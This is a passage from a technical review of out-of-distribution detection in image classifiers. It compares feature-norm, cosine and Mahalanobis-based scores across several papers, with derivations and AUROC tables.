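where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. It is low when each class forms a tight cluster compared with the distances between classes. CFC measures how far the class means are from the class weights. It sums, over the classes, the length of the difference between the mean feature vector and the weight vector, after scaling each by the size of its whole matrix. It is zero if the two sets of vectors match.

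Zhang and Xiang report that a lower WFC goes with a better MaxNorm and a lower CFC with a better MaxCosine. In the six networks above, a lower WFC always goes with a better MaxNorm. The link between CFC and MaxCosine is looser, and among the linear classifiers the network with the lowest CFC has the worst MaxCosine. Zhang and Xiang plot each relation for eight cosine-classifier networks but give no correlation coefficients. Because those networks differ mainly in their loss, the plots can't show whether compactness itself improves MaxNorm or whether center loss does so in some other way.

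Their theory doesn't settle this either. They derive a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss for features and weights of a given size, and show that WFC and CFC are both zero when the loss reaches this bound. In real networks, the loss stays well above it. Center loss lowers WFC and raises CFC relative to cross-entropy, and focal loss does the opposite. Accordingly, in the cosine-classifier rows of the table, each loss improves one factor of MaxLogit and worsens the other.

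DML+ exploits this by training two cosine classifiers, one with focal loss and one with center loss. It adds MaxCosine from the first to MaxNorm from the second, with $\lambda = 1$. The AUROCs below are averages over far-OOD sets, except in the ImageNet row, which uses iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures.

| ID data and network | MaxLogit, ordinary training | MaxCosine, focal network | MaxNorm, center network | DML+ |
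|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 | 90.45 | 97.25 | 97.26 | 98.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 80.96 | 90.90 | 89.84 | 91.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 83.28 | 89.06 | 84.28 | 87.88 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.96 | 90.89 | 82.76 | 92.19 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.60 | 91.10 | 92.35 | 93.16 |

On ImageNet the norm did better than the cosine, but the two were measured on different networks, so this is not a comparison within one model. The norm was ahead by four to five points on plants, animals and scenes but behind by nine on Textures (85.2% against 94.4%). On the ResNet-34, the norm was hardly better than MaxLogit, and adding the norm to the cosine lowered the AUROC by 1.2 points.

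Near-OOD results are less consistent. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Zhang and Xiang report AUROCs of 76.9% for ordinary MaxLogit, 73.2% for the norm-based network and 76.7% for DML+. The cosine-based network scored about two points below MaxLogit on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, the other near-OOD set, it scored 94.8% against MaxLogit's 76.0%. This difference suggests that something besides the novelty of the classes, perhaps the way the images were resized, helped the detector. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the norm helped, raising the AUROC from 84.7% to 91.1%.

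Some of the gain from DML+ could come simply from using two networks. To check this, Zhang and Xiang averaged the logits of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random seeds. This raised the AUROC of MaxLogit by a little over two points, to 91.6%, while DML+ reached 97.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the training method.

### Detectors that use only the angle

Nguyen and colleagues drop the norm and also replace the class weights with the mean training feature of each class. Their score, Class Typical Matching (CTM), is the largest cosine between $z$ and any of these means. An intermediate version uses the cosine with the class weights instead, which isolates the effect of the norm, the biases and the weight lengths.

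| Network and ID data | Unmodified | Cosine with class weights | Cosine with class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

Dropping the norm helped on the WRN-40-2, as it did for Zhang and Xiang on the same six OOD sets, but it made detection five points worse on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Xiang's tests fit this pattern, with DML gaining 1.4 points over MaxLogit on the WRN-40-2 and only 0.2 on a DenseNet. The angle to the class weights is evidently a better score than the logit on only some architectures.

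Switching from class weights to class means made a larger difference, 14 points on the DenseNet with CIFAR-100. Under complete neural collapse, the class weights would point the same way as the class means only after the overall mean was subtracted from the class means, and CTM does not subtract it. Its class means therefore share a component that an unfamiliar input may lack, which could explain the gain. Another possible reason is that these networks are some way from complete collapse.

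Nguyen and colleagues justify the cosine with the gradient that GradNorm uses. Instead of measuring its size, they take the cosine between the gradients of two inputs, the test image and a hypothetical input whose features equal the class mean $\mu_k$. Each gradient is a product of output terms and features, so the cosine splits in two:

$$\cos(u - p',\, u - p) \cdot \cos(\mu_k, z).$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution, and $p$ and $p'$ are the softmax outputs for the test image and for $\mu_k$. Both feature lengths cancel. The derivation explains how a gradient-based score can be independent of feature length. However, it assumes that OOD inputs have less influence on typical ID inputs, and only the experiments support that.

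*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) had earlier used the cosine in training. It applies softmax to cosines multiplied by a scale $s$ and uses the largest cosine as the detection score. The network predicts $s$ for each input from $z$, so the length of $z$ can still affect the predicted probabilities through $s$.

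Techapanurak and colleagues separated the contributions in an ablation on CIFAR-100, with resized Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. The MSP of an ordinary network had an AUROC of 76.6%. Multiplying ordinary logits by the predicted scale raised it to 88.7%, replacing the logits with cosines raised it to 91.3%, and removing weight decay from the last layer raised it to 95.8%. About 12 of the 19 points gained came before the model used cosines. Techapanurak and colleagues leave open the question of why the method works so well. The method also lowered accuracy on their larger CIFAR-100 network, from 81.0% to 78.5%.

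### Detectors that treat length as a warning

Some detectors measure how far $z$ lies from the training features or how rare it is, so a longer $z$ makes an input look more OOD, whereas in MaxLogit it makes the input look more ID. If ID inputs tend to have longer features than OOD inputs, length makes these detectors less accurate. Dividing it out will then help them, even when a larger norm would be useful evidence that an input is ID.

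In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network, to estimate how common each feature vector is. They interpret feature length as the classifier's confidence. A very clear picture of a cat may therefore have an unusually long feature vector, and a density model will then assign it a low density. Scaling all features to length one raised the flow's AUROC on a ResNet-50 from 49.8% to 81.8% on iNaturalist and from 87.0% to 98.2% on Textures. The energy score on the same network still did better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places365, so the result is not evidence that the norm is useless to a logit score.

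*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) gives an example of the same effect. One of its scores is the length of the part of the feature vector that points away from the ID features, with large values indicating OOD inputs. An ID feature scores 0.5 and an OOD feature scores 0.3, which is the wrong order. Dividing each score by the feature's total length gives about 0.05 and 0.71, which corrects the order. These numbers imply total lengths of about 10 and 0.4. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, dividing by length raised AUROC by 16 to 18 points on every backbone.

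The Mahalanobis distance, a standard score based on class means, has a similar problem:

$$M(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $z$ to a class is $M = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the class mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class means. For ID features of the class, $M$ averages $d$, the number of feature dimensions. If $z$ shrinks to zero, $M$ becomes $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. When that value is less than $d$, an all-zero feature vector looks more typical of the class than an average member does. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows this effect on SwinV2, a vision transformer, by multiplying the features of OOD images by a constant. When the features were scaled to about half their original length, the detector accepted every OOD image as ID.

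The same paper concludes that this violates the basic assumptions of detectors that use the feature norm, and that such detectors might need special training. The scaling experiment does not by itself support that conclusion, because a norm-based detector would reject the shortened vectors. It shows that shortening a vector has opposite effects on detection by Mahalanobis distance and detection by feature norm.

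*CORE* compares the Mahalanobis distance on five networks with a version that first scales the features to length one. The scaled version had the higher average AUROC on all five, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on Swin-B, another vision transformer, to 19 points on a ResNet-50.

### Transformers

Removing length helps less on Swin transformers, and it can hurt detection on scene images. When Cook, Lavoie and Waslander normalised the features of Swin-T, the AUROC rose by 5.1 points on Textures and 2.9 on iNaturalist but fell on the two scene sets, by 0.3 on SUN and 2.5 on Places365. In *CORE*, scaling the features of Swin-B to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered the AUROC by 2.5 points on SUN and 3.3 on Places365. Length in these models therefore appears to contain some information about scenes, even for detectors that treat it as a sign that an input is OOD.

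The architecture gives a reason to expect differences. In ViT-B/16, the last operation before the classifier is layer normalisation, which rescales each input's 768 activations to mean zero and variance one, then applies learned gains and offsets. Before the gains and offsets, every feature vector has L2 length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so length can vary between inputs only because the gains and offsets differ across units. Swin-B also applies layer normalisation, but then averages the vectors of many image regions. The average is shorter when these vectors point in different directions, so its length partly reflects how uniform the image is.

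GradNorm fails badly on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, where its average AUROC in *CORE* was 51.8% and 39.3%, compared with 81.7% on a ResNet-50. With the L2 length nearly fixed, the L1 norm in its score mostly measures how evenly the activation is spread. For example, $(5, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$ both have an L2 length of 5 but have L1 norms of 5 and 7. If familiar images excite a few units strongly and unfamiliar ones excite many units weakly, the L1 norm will be higher for unfamiliar images. This explanation is a conjecture, because *CORE* does not test the feature norm as a score by itself.

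Logit scores also lose some of their advantage over the MSP on transformers. In *CORE*, energy's AUROC was 3.2 points higher than the MSP's on ResNet-50, but 0.6 points lower on ViT-B/16 and 1.0 lower on Swin-B. Energy's FPR95 was still about seven points better on both transformers. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander found a much larger loss on Swin-T, with an average AUROC of 76.8% for energy and 83.3% for the MSP.

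### What the predicted class's logit leaves out

*CORE* adds a second angle to the energy score. It compares the direction of the residual $z_\perp$, the part of $z$ at right angles to the predicted class's weight, with the average residual direction of training images from that class:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \cos\left(z_\perp, \mu_\perp^{(\hat{y})}\right).$$

Images of real dogs may share features that the classifier doesn't need to recognise a dog, and an unfamiliar image that merely resembles a dog may lack them. The final score is the sum of $S_{\text{mem}}$ and the energy score, each standardised using its ID mean and standard deviation. The class directions for ImageNet came from only about 13 training images per class.

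| ID data and network | Energy | Residual direction | Sum (CORE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |

The residual direction does not use feature length, yet it beat energy on all three ImageNet networks. Energy was better on CIFAR-100, and combining the two did best everywhere.

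The network sizes suggest that much of *CORE*'s gain over the energy score comes from directions that affect the logits, but whose class-specific pattern the energy score reduces to one number. *CORE* attributes the gain to information that the classifier discards, but the gain was smallest in ResNet-18, at 1.8 points. That network has 512 features and 100 classes, so at least 412 dimensions of $z$ lie outside the span of the class weights. Swin-B has 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves as few as 24 dimensions outside, and its gain was 6.7 points. In ViT-B/16 the 1,000 weights can span all 768 dimensions, and the gain was still 5.0 points.

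*CORE* also argues that energy and the residual direction fail on different images because the two parts of $z$ are perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still vary together from image to image. The correlation between the two scores on ID images was below 0.1 on three of the five networks but 0.49 on the WRN-40-2. The method can also do worse than energy alone when the ID and OOD classes are very similar. On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its AUROC was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy.

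### Results that cannot be compared directly

Some disagreements between these papers come from differences in the networks and test images. ReAct, a detector that clips the largest activations before computing the energy score, averaged an AUROC of 48.8% on ImageNet in Zhang and Xiang's experiments, no better than guessing. It averaged 93.3% in Cook, Lavoie and Waslander's experiments on the same four sources of OOD images. Both groups used a ResNet-50, but Zhang and Xiang trained theirs from scratch to 72.2% accuracy, while Cook and colleagues used a standard PyTorch model with 76.1%. Either the training or Zhang and Xiang's implementation of ReAct could explain the gap. In both cases, their ranking of DML above ReAct on ImageNet is not reliable. The MaxLogit results agree much better, at 86.6% for Zhang and Xiang and 87.0% for Nguyen and colleagues.

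Comparisons involving cosine classifiers also depend on the scale that multiplies the cosines. Zhang and Xiang use a scale of 40 on every dataset. Techapanurak and colleagues tried several fixed scales. The best was 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, and a scale of 128 reduced the CIFAR-10 AUROC to 62.0%. A poor result for a cosine classifier may therefore reflect its scale.

Techapanurak and colleagues also found that the widely used cropped versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet have a black frame two pixels wide. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, removing the frame from cropped LSUN lowered the AUROC of the MSP from 82.9% to 78.5% and that of their cosine score from 96.7% to 95.5%. If Zhang and Xiang used the same files, the frame may partly explain why scores containing the norm did well on cropped LSUN.

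## In what sense is feature magnitude the confidence of a hidden classifier?

Feature length is only one of two factors in MaxLogit, but Park and colleagues make a stronger claim about it than the logit formulas support. They argue that the L1 length of a hidden layer is itself the largest logit of a second classifier that can be built from the trained network's weights. If they are right, length separates ID from OOD inputs for the same reason that MaxLogit does.

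### Constructing the hidden classifier

Take a network of fully connected layers without biases. Every hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero. For a given input, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D$ that has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Let $h$ be the activations of some hidden layer, and suppose that $z$ is the next layer after it. The logits are then

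$$f = W_{\text{out}}^\top z = W_{\text{out}}^\top D \, W^\top h = C h.$$

The matrix $C$ has one row per class and one column per unit of $h$. If there are more layers in between, $C$ is a longer product of the same kind, and the equation is still exact.

The hidden classifier replaces every entry of $C$ with its sign, $+1$ if the entry is positive and $-1$ otherwise:

$$\tilde f_k = \sum_i b_{ki} h_i, \qquad b_{ki} = \text{sign}(c_{ki}).$$

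The hidden logit of class $k$ is the total activation of the units with a positive weight for that class, minus the total activation of all other units.

Replacing each weight with its sign can change the prediction. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 1 and 3, and the weights are $(4, -1)$ for class 1 and $(-3, 1)$ for class 2. The logits are 1 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. The hidden logits are −2 and 2, so the hidden classifier predicts class 2.

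Park and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that training has gone far enough for two conditions to hold. In the row for the correct class, the sign is $+1$ for every unit that is on and $-1$ for every unit that is off. In the row for any other class, the signs give a negative hidden logit. The hidden classifier then predicts the correct class. They don't derive these conditions from the loss.

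The hidden classifier also depends on the layer. At the last hidden layer, $C$ is just the matrix of class weights, so all inputs share one hidden classifier. At earlier layers, $C$ contains $D$, which depends on the input, so two images that switch on different units later in the network can have different sign matrices. Comparing their hidden logits then means comparing the outputs of two different classifiers. But because the matrix is fixed at the last hidden layer, the signs there can match the activation pattern only if every image of a class switches on exactly the same units. Complete neural collapse would ensure this for the training images, because all the features of a class would coincide.

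### The bound and its proof

For any input, ID or OOD, and any class $k$, the theorem states that

$$0 \;\le\; \|z\|_1 - \tilde f_k \;\le\; \|z\|_\infty \sum_i \left| \text{sign}(z_i) - b_{ki} \right|.$$

Here $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest activation in absolute value, and a unit that is off has sign $-1$. To prove the theorem, write each absolute value as $|z_i| = \text{sign}(z_i) \, z_i$. The difference between the norm and the hidden logit is then

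$$\|z\|_1 - \tilde f_k = \sum_i \left( \text{sign}(z_i) - b_{ki} \right) z_i.$$

The term is zero if the two signs agree and $2|z_i|$ if they disagree. No term is negative, which gives the lower bound, and replacing every $|z_i|$ with the largest activation gives the upper bound. When all the signs match for the correct class, the difference is zero, so the hidden logit of that class equals the L1 norm. It is also the largest hidden logit, because no hidden logit can exceed the L1 norm.

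With ReLU, the norm exceeds the hidden logit by exactly twice the total activation of the units with a negative sign. Inactive units contribute nothing, so the two are equal exactly when no active unit has a negative sign, which is a weaker condition than the theorem's.

Four units are enough to show what the norm misses. Suppose the signs for the predicted class are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$:

| Features | L1 norm | Hidden logit | Difference | Upper bound on difference |
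|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

A detector that uses the L1 norm can't separate these inputs, but the hidden classifier gives the second vector a much lower score because 40% of that vector's activation is on units that count against the class.

### A short vector rules out confidence, but a long one does not establish it

The L1 norm of a feature vector is at least as large as every hidden logit, so a small norm implies low hidden confidence in every class. Hidden confidence can be high when the norm is large, but it doesn't have to be.

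This one-sided guarantee doesn't need the signs, because an ordinary logit without a bias also can't exceed the length of the class weight times the L2 norm of $z$. But a hidden logit reaches its limit more easily. An ordinary logit does so only if $z$ points exactly along the class weight, whereas a hidden logit reaches the L1 norm whenever all the activation is on positive-sign units, however it is spread among them. For example, $(3, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 4.5, 0, 0)$ both reach it.

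It is also easy to find some classifier for which the L1 norm is a logit. With ReLU, the norm is the sum of the activations, which is the logit of a class whose weights are all $+1$, even in an untrained network. The theorem is informative because it takes the signs from trained weights, so it matters whether the hidden classifier built from them predicts the right classes.

Detection requires a further step, from low confidence on OOD inputs to short feature vectors. Park and colleagues take it in a corollary, which assumes that the largest hidden logit of an OOD input, plus a margin $\delta$, is below the largest hidden logit of every ID input. The margin must be at least the upper bound on the OOD input's own difference. Then

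$$\|z_{\text{OOD}}\|_1 \;\le\; \max_k \tilde f_k(\text{OOD}) + \delta \;<\; \max_k \tilde f_k(\text{ID}) \;\le\; \|z_{\text{ID}}\|_1.$$

The premise assumes most of the conclusion, because it takes for granted that the hidden classifier is less confident on OOD inputs. Park and colleagues cite earlier learning theory for this. The premise is also demanding, since if $(2, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ is the OOD input, every ID input needs a hidden logit above $1 + 8 = 9$, although the OOD vector's L1 norm is only 5. If the premise held for all OOD inputs, the norm would separate them perfectly from ID inputs, with an AUROC of 100%. Measured AUROCs are lower, so at best the corollary describes an ideal case.

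### Length as summed evidence

Length has a second interpretation, which uses the L2 norm and the ordinary logits. Suppose the class weights have equal length $w$ and equal spacing, as under neural collapse, and there are no biases. Put the weights in the columns of a matrix $W$, so that the sum of the squared logits is $z^\top W W^\top z$. The dot product of a weight with itself is $w^2$, and with any other weight it is $-w^2/(K-1)$. The table of all these dot products is therefore

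$$W^\top W = \frac{w^2 K}{K-1} \left( I - \tfrac{1}{K} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The matrix in brackets is a projection, so every non-zero eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ is $w^2 K/(K-1)$. The matrix $W W^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. It multiplies any vector in the span of the weights by that number and sends any vector at right angles to the span to zero. Hence

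$$\sum_k f_k^2 = \frac{w^2 K}{K-1} \, \|z_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

This is the square of the earlier relation between the logit norm and $\|z_{\text{in}}\|$. In the three-class example, the constant is 6 and the familiar input has length 10, so its squared logits sum to $6 \times 10^2 = 600$.

If we treat a squared logit as the strength of the evidence for or against a class, the squared length of $z_{\text{in}}$ is the total evidence, up to a constant. Most of that evidence may not favour the predicted class. For the familiar input, the total is 600, of which 256 is evidence for class 1 and 338 is evidence against class 3. Input B, halfway between classes 1 and 2, has a total of 2,400, four times as much, yet those two classes tie. The top class's share of the total is $\cos^2\theta \, (K-1)/K$, which is 43% for the familiar input and 17% for B. In this interpretation, length measures how strongly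 the input affects the classifier overall, and the cosine measures how far that effect favours one class.

The identity doesn't require any signs to match, but it is about the L2 norm, whereas the hidden-classifier theorem is about L1. Park and colleagues argue that the norms behave similarly because each limits the other. The L1 norm is always between $\|z\|_2$ and $\sqrt{d}\,\|z\|_2$, where $d$ is the number of units. With 512 units, the upper limit is nearly 23 times the lower one, so the two norms can rank inputs quite differently. The two vectors in the four-unit example have the same L1 norm, but their L2 norms are 3.6 and 2.7.

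### Measurements on trained networks

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on a network with five fully connected hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). As training went on, each layer's hidden classifier became more accurate and its predictions more certain. The difference between the L1 norm and the correct class's hidden logit shrank as a share of the norm, and so did the mismatch between the signs. The trends were similar with two other activation functions, with and without biases, and on SVHN and MNIST.

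For ReLU, this relative difference is twice the share of the activation on units with a negative sign. With random signs, that share would be about half and the relative difference about 1. A shrinking difference therefore means that training is moving activation onto the units that favour the correct class. The two trends did not match perfectly, which is to be expected because a sign mismatch at a unit that is off does not affect the difference.

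These networks scale the embedding (the vector used in the loss) to length one, and their logits are cosines divided by a temperature of 0.1 rather than the outputs of an ordinary linear classifier. The theorem still applies, since dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any weight. But lengthening the embedding no longer lowers the loss, as with Zhang and Xiang's cosine classifiers. Park and colleagues argue that maximising a cosine is equivalent to maximising a dot product under a limit on length. But a cosine is the same at every length, so we can't tell from this argument which inputs end up with longer vectors.

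The accuracy of a hidden classifier is defined only for images that belong to a class, so the measurements so far concern ID images. A more direct test for OOD detection is to use the largest hidden logit itself as the score. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an average AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 36.9% over five OOD sets, compared with 92.4% and 43.0% for the L1 norm of the same layer. Because the results differ, the norm only approximately equals the largest hidden logit. The norm leaves out the activation on units that count against the class, and that activation appears to help with detection.

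A ResNet-50 with a projection head, a small network between the backbone and the embedding, gave a much worse result. It classified 78.7% of ImageNet images correctly, yet the L1 norm of the head's hidden layer had an AUROC of only 58.0%, so good classification doesn't guarantee a useful norm. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to what the norm leaves out when units switch off, which is why they introduced their negative-aware norm.

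### Changing the labels

The theorem doesn't depend on what the classes are, so it should apply to any set of labels that a network can learn to tell apart. To test this, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images five times, with a different set of labels each time. They used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer as the score and tested it against six OOD sets.

| Labels | What the images in a class share | Norm separates OOD from training images | Result carries over to test images |
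|---|---|---|---|
| True classes | The kind of object | Yes | Yes |
| Every image its own class | Nothing, one image per class | Yes | No |
| Every image its own class, with randomly altered copies | The original image | Yes | Yes |
| Random choice of two classes | Nothing | Yes | No |
| The same class for all images | Every image is in it | No | Small gap, but little to carry over |

To separate OOD images from the training images, the network only had to learn to discriminate between classes, even meaningless ones. Separating OOD images from test images also required the images within each class to be related. Park and colleagues call these requirements memorisation and generalisation.

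Networks trained on random labels are the most informative case for what feature length means. Such a network gives long feature vectors to the images it has memorised, but its feature norm is much worse at separating new frog photographs from OOD images. Length in this network indicates whether it has fitted a particular image. Length can indicate that an image belongs to a known class only if the network has learned something that new images of that class share.

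Park and colleagues state both requirements as "if and only if", a strong claim to base on five networks that share one architecture and one training set. The single-class network is also weak evidence about test images. Its gap between training and test performance is small, but its norm didn't separate OOD images even from the training images.

*BootOOD* (2025) calls the feature norm a "class-agnostic confidence proxy" and adds a small output head to predict a feature's distance from the overall centre. It blends training images to stand in for OOD inputs and trains the head to predict smaller distances for them than for ID images. This training strengthens the link between norm and familiarity that the method uses, so a good result wouldn't show that ordinary training produces the link.

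### Activation entropy

Park and colleagues also relate the norm to how evenly the units divide up the ID images. If a unit is on for a share $p$ of the images, its activation entropy is

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p) \log (1-p).$$

The entropy is zero for a unit that is always on or always off, and peaks at 0.69 for a unit that is on for half the images. The argument is that training raises the hidden logit of the correct class, which turns a unit on for the classes where its sign is $+1$ and off for the others. If all images have the same label, no unit has to be on for some images and off for others.

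They conclude that training with several classes maximises the entropy, but their argument supports only the claim that the entropy is above zero. A unit that is on for exactly one of ten equally common classes has an entropy of 0.33, less than half the maximum.

In the experiment, entropy rose during training in the four networks that had several classes but not in the one with a single class, where the images ended up with nearly the same pattern of active units. In those four networks, epochs with higher entropy also tended to have a higher AUROC for the norm. But both rise as a network trains, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The entropy also grew more in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18, where the norm detected OOD images better, but many other things change with depth too. Finally, the entropy depends only on the ID images, so we can't tell from it how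 long the features of OOD images are.

### Why unfamiliar inputs get shorter features

The theorem gives length a meaning under certain conditions, but leaves open why OOD inputs have shorter vectors. One older explanation, which Park and colleagues discuss, starts from the cross-entropy loss. At $T = 1$, this loss is the energy score minus the logit of the true class $y$. For a fixed direction of $z$ and no biases, its slope in the length $r$ is

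$$\frac{dL}{dr} = \sum_k p_k g_k - g_y,$$

where $g_k$ is the logit of class $k$ per unit of length. Take input A from the three-class example, which has length 3 and leans towards class 1. If class 1 is correct, the slope is −0.02, so a longer vector would lower the loss slightly. If class 2 is correct, the slope is 1.34, and the loss falls quickly as the vector shrinks. Training therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of images that the network classifies correctly and shorten those of images that it gets wrong. The explanation then assumes that the network treats OOD inputs like the hard training images.

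Park and colleagues object that with weight decay, feature vectors get shorter overall during training, yet the separation remains. This counts against the claim that training always makes ID vectors longer, but not against the claim that correctly classified images get longer vectors than misclassified ones. Networks trained with cosine logits are a bigger problem for the explanation, because their loss ignores length. Park and colleagues still found a separation by length in such networks, and in Zhang and Xiang's tests the norm detected OOD images better with a cosine classifier than with a linear one.

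*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) explains how embeddings can grow longer during training even when the loss ignores their length. Self-supervised learning trains without labels, typically by making the embeddings of two altered copies of an image point the same way. The gradient of a cosine is always at right angles to the embedding, because moving along the embedding leaves the cosine unchanged. The gradient's size is $\sin\phi / \|z\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle to the other copy's embedding. By Pythagoras, a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. With a step size of 1 and $\phi = 90°$, a vector of length 1 grows to 1.41, while one of length 10 grows only to 10.0005. Embeddings therefore grow longer in regions that training updates often, although more and more slowly.

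In a simulation where one class supplied about half of the training data and the next about a quarter, the more frequent classes ended up with longer embeddings. Draganov and colleagues also trained two self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. Embeddings of CIFAR-10 test images were slightly shorter than those of the training images, and those of CIFAR-100 images were much shorter. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern.

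On this account, length reflects exposure during training more than degree of belief, and part of it reflects how common a class was in the training data. The account has a gap because the proof assumes each embedding is updated directly, whereas real training changes the network's weights, which moves all the embeddings at once. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether one can derive a bound linking length to accuracy or to distance from the training data.

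*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a different explanation for self-supervised training, describing longer vectors as an easy way to reduce the cosine similarity between samples. That can't work if the loss uses true cosines, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to any other vector.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trace the loss of feature length through the layers. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the activations of training images lie mostly along them. Rotating MNIST digits or adding noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced the share of the activations along those directions and shrank the output of the weight matrices. The effect grew from layer to layer. Most of the remaining signal came from the biases,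 which don't depend on the input.

Kang and colleagues also measured what a network predicts when the activations near the end are zero. The prediction was close to the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data. If the classes are equally common, that guess is uniform, so a short vector goes with an undecided prediction. If 90% of the training images were from one class, the same mechanism would give an MSP of about 0.9 at zero length, as in the earlier example with biases. They found the drift towards the constant guess on eight datasets of images and text, with exceptions that included adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network). Their test inputs were covariate shifts, such as sketches of known objects, so the result may not apply in the same way to new classes.

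### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that new classes have short vectors because each unit of $z$ responds to some pattern in the image, and an unfamiliar object contains fewer of the patterns that the network has learned. They hypothesize that detectors based on MaxLogit succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and much less by detecting new ones. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes had about 10 activations above 1 on average, while images of the other four classes had about 6.

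To find out which features go missing, they used the PASCAL dataset, which marks the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others as new. In the images of known objects, they blurred the object, left the background alone, and recorded how each activation changed. If a feature's activation fell on average, the feature was responding to something in the object, and they call it a presence feature. If its activation rose, they call it an absence feature. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for the class, which gives four types.

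The table shows how much each type lowered the largest logit for one image of a new object, compared with the average known image of the predicted class.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Class weight | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.13 |
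| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.05 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the drop. Dietterich and Guyer chose the image whose largest logit was the lowest of all, so it is the clearest case. But positive presence features also explained nearly all of the variation in the score across all 857 images of new objects.

This result is partly arithmetic. A high logit comes from large activations with positive weights, so when a logit is much lower than usual, most of the drop must come from the features that normally raise it. The finding that these features respond to the object rather than the background is more informative.

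Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **MaxLogit should beat the Mahalanobis distance**, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. It did, on all five datasets, for example with an AUROC of 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10. But *Mahalanobis++* offers another reason for such failures, since short OOD vectors can look typical to the Mahalanobis distance, so this result doesn't single out the familiarity hypothesis.
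- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC of MaxLogit against new objects fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing.
- **Training on additional classes should help**, because it produces more informative features. With 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes in training, the AUROC for telling ten known classes from ten new ones rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. The larger training set is another possible reason for the gain.

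The blurring test shows most clearly how familiarity differs from confidence. A network can give a low score to a car behind a hedge, even though it recognizes cars well, because it detects few of the features it has learned. Similarly, a short feature vector can come from a new object or from a familiar one that is hard to see.

The hypothesis also helps explain when the L1 norm and the hidden logit will agree. A hidden logit is the activation that supports the class minus the activation that opposes it. If an unfamiliar object only activates fewer features, both the norm and the hidden logit fall, so the norm is a good substitute for the logit. If the object also activates features that oppose the predicted class, the norm can stay as high as before while the hidden logit drops, as with the two vectors of L1 norm 5.

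In some cases both scores stay high. Dietterich and Guyer expect detection to fail if an image contains a familiar object next to a new one, because the familiar object activates its usual features. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. That wouldn't help when a new class closely resembles a known one, because networks tend to mistake it for the known class with high confidence. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap".

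## What does the ordinary norm miss when units switch off, and does the negative-aware norm recover it?

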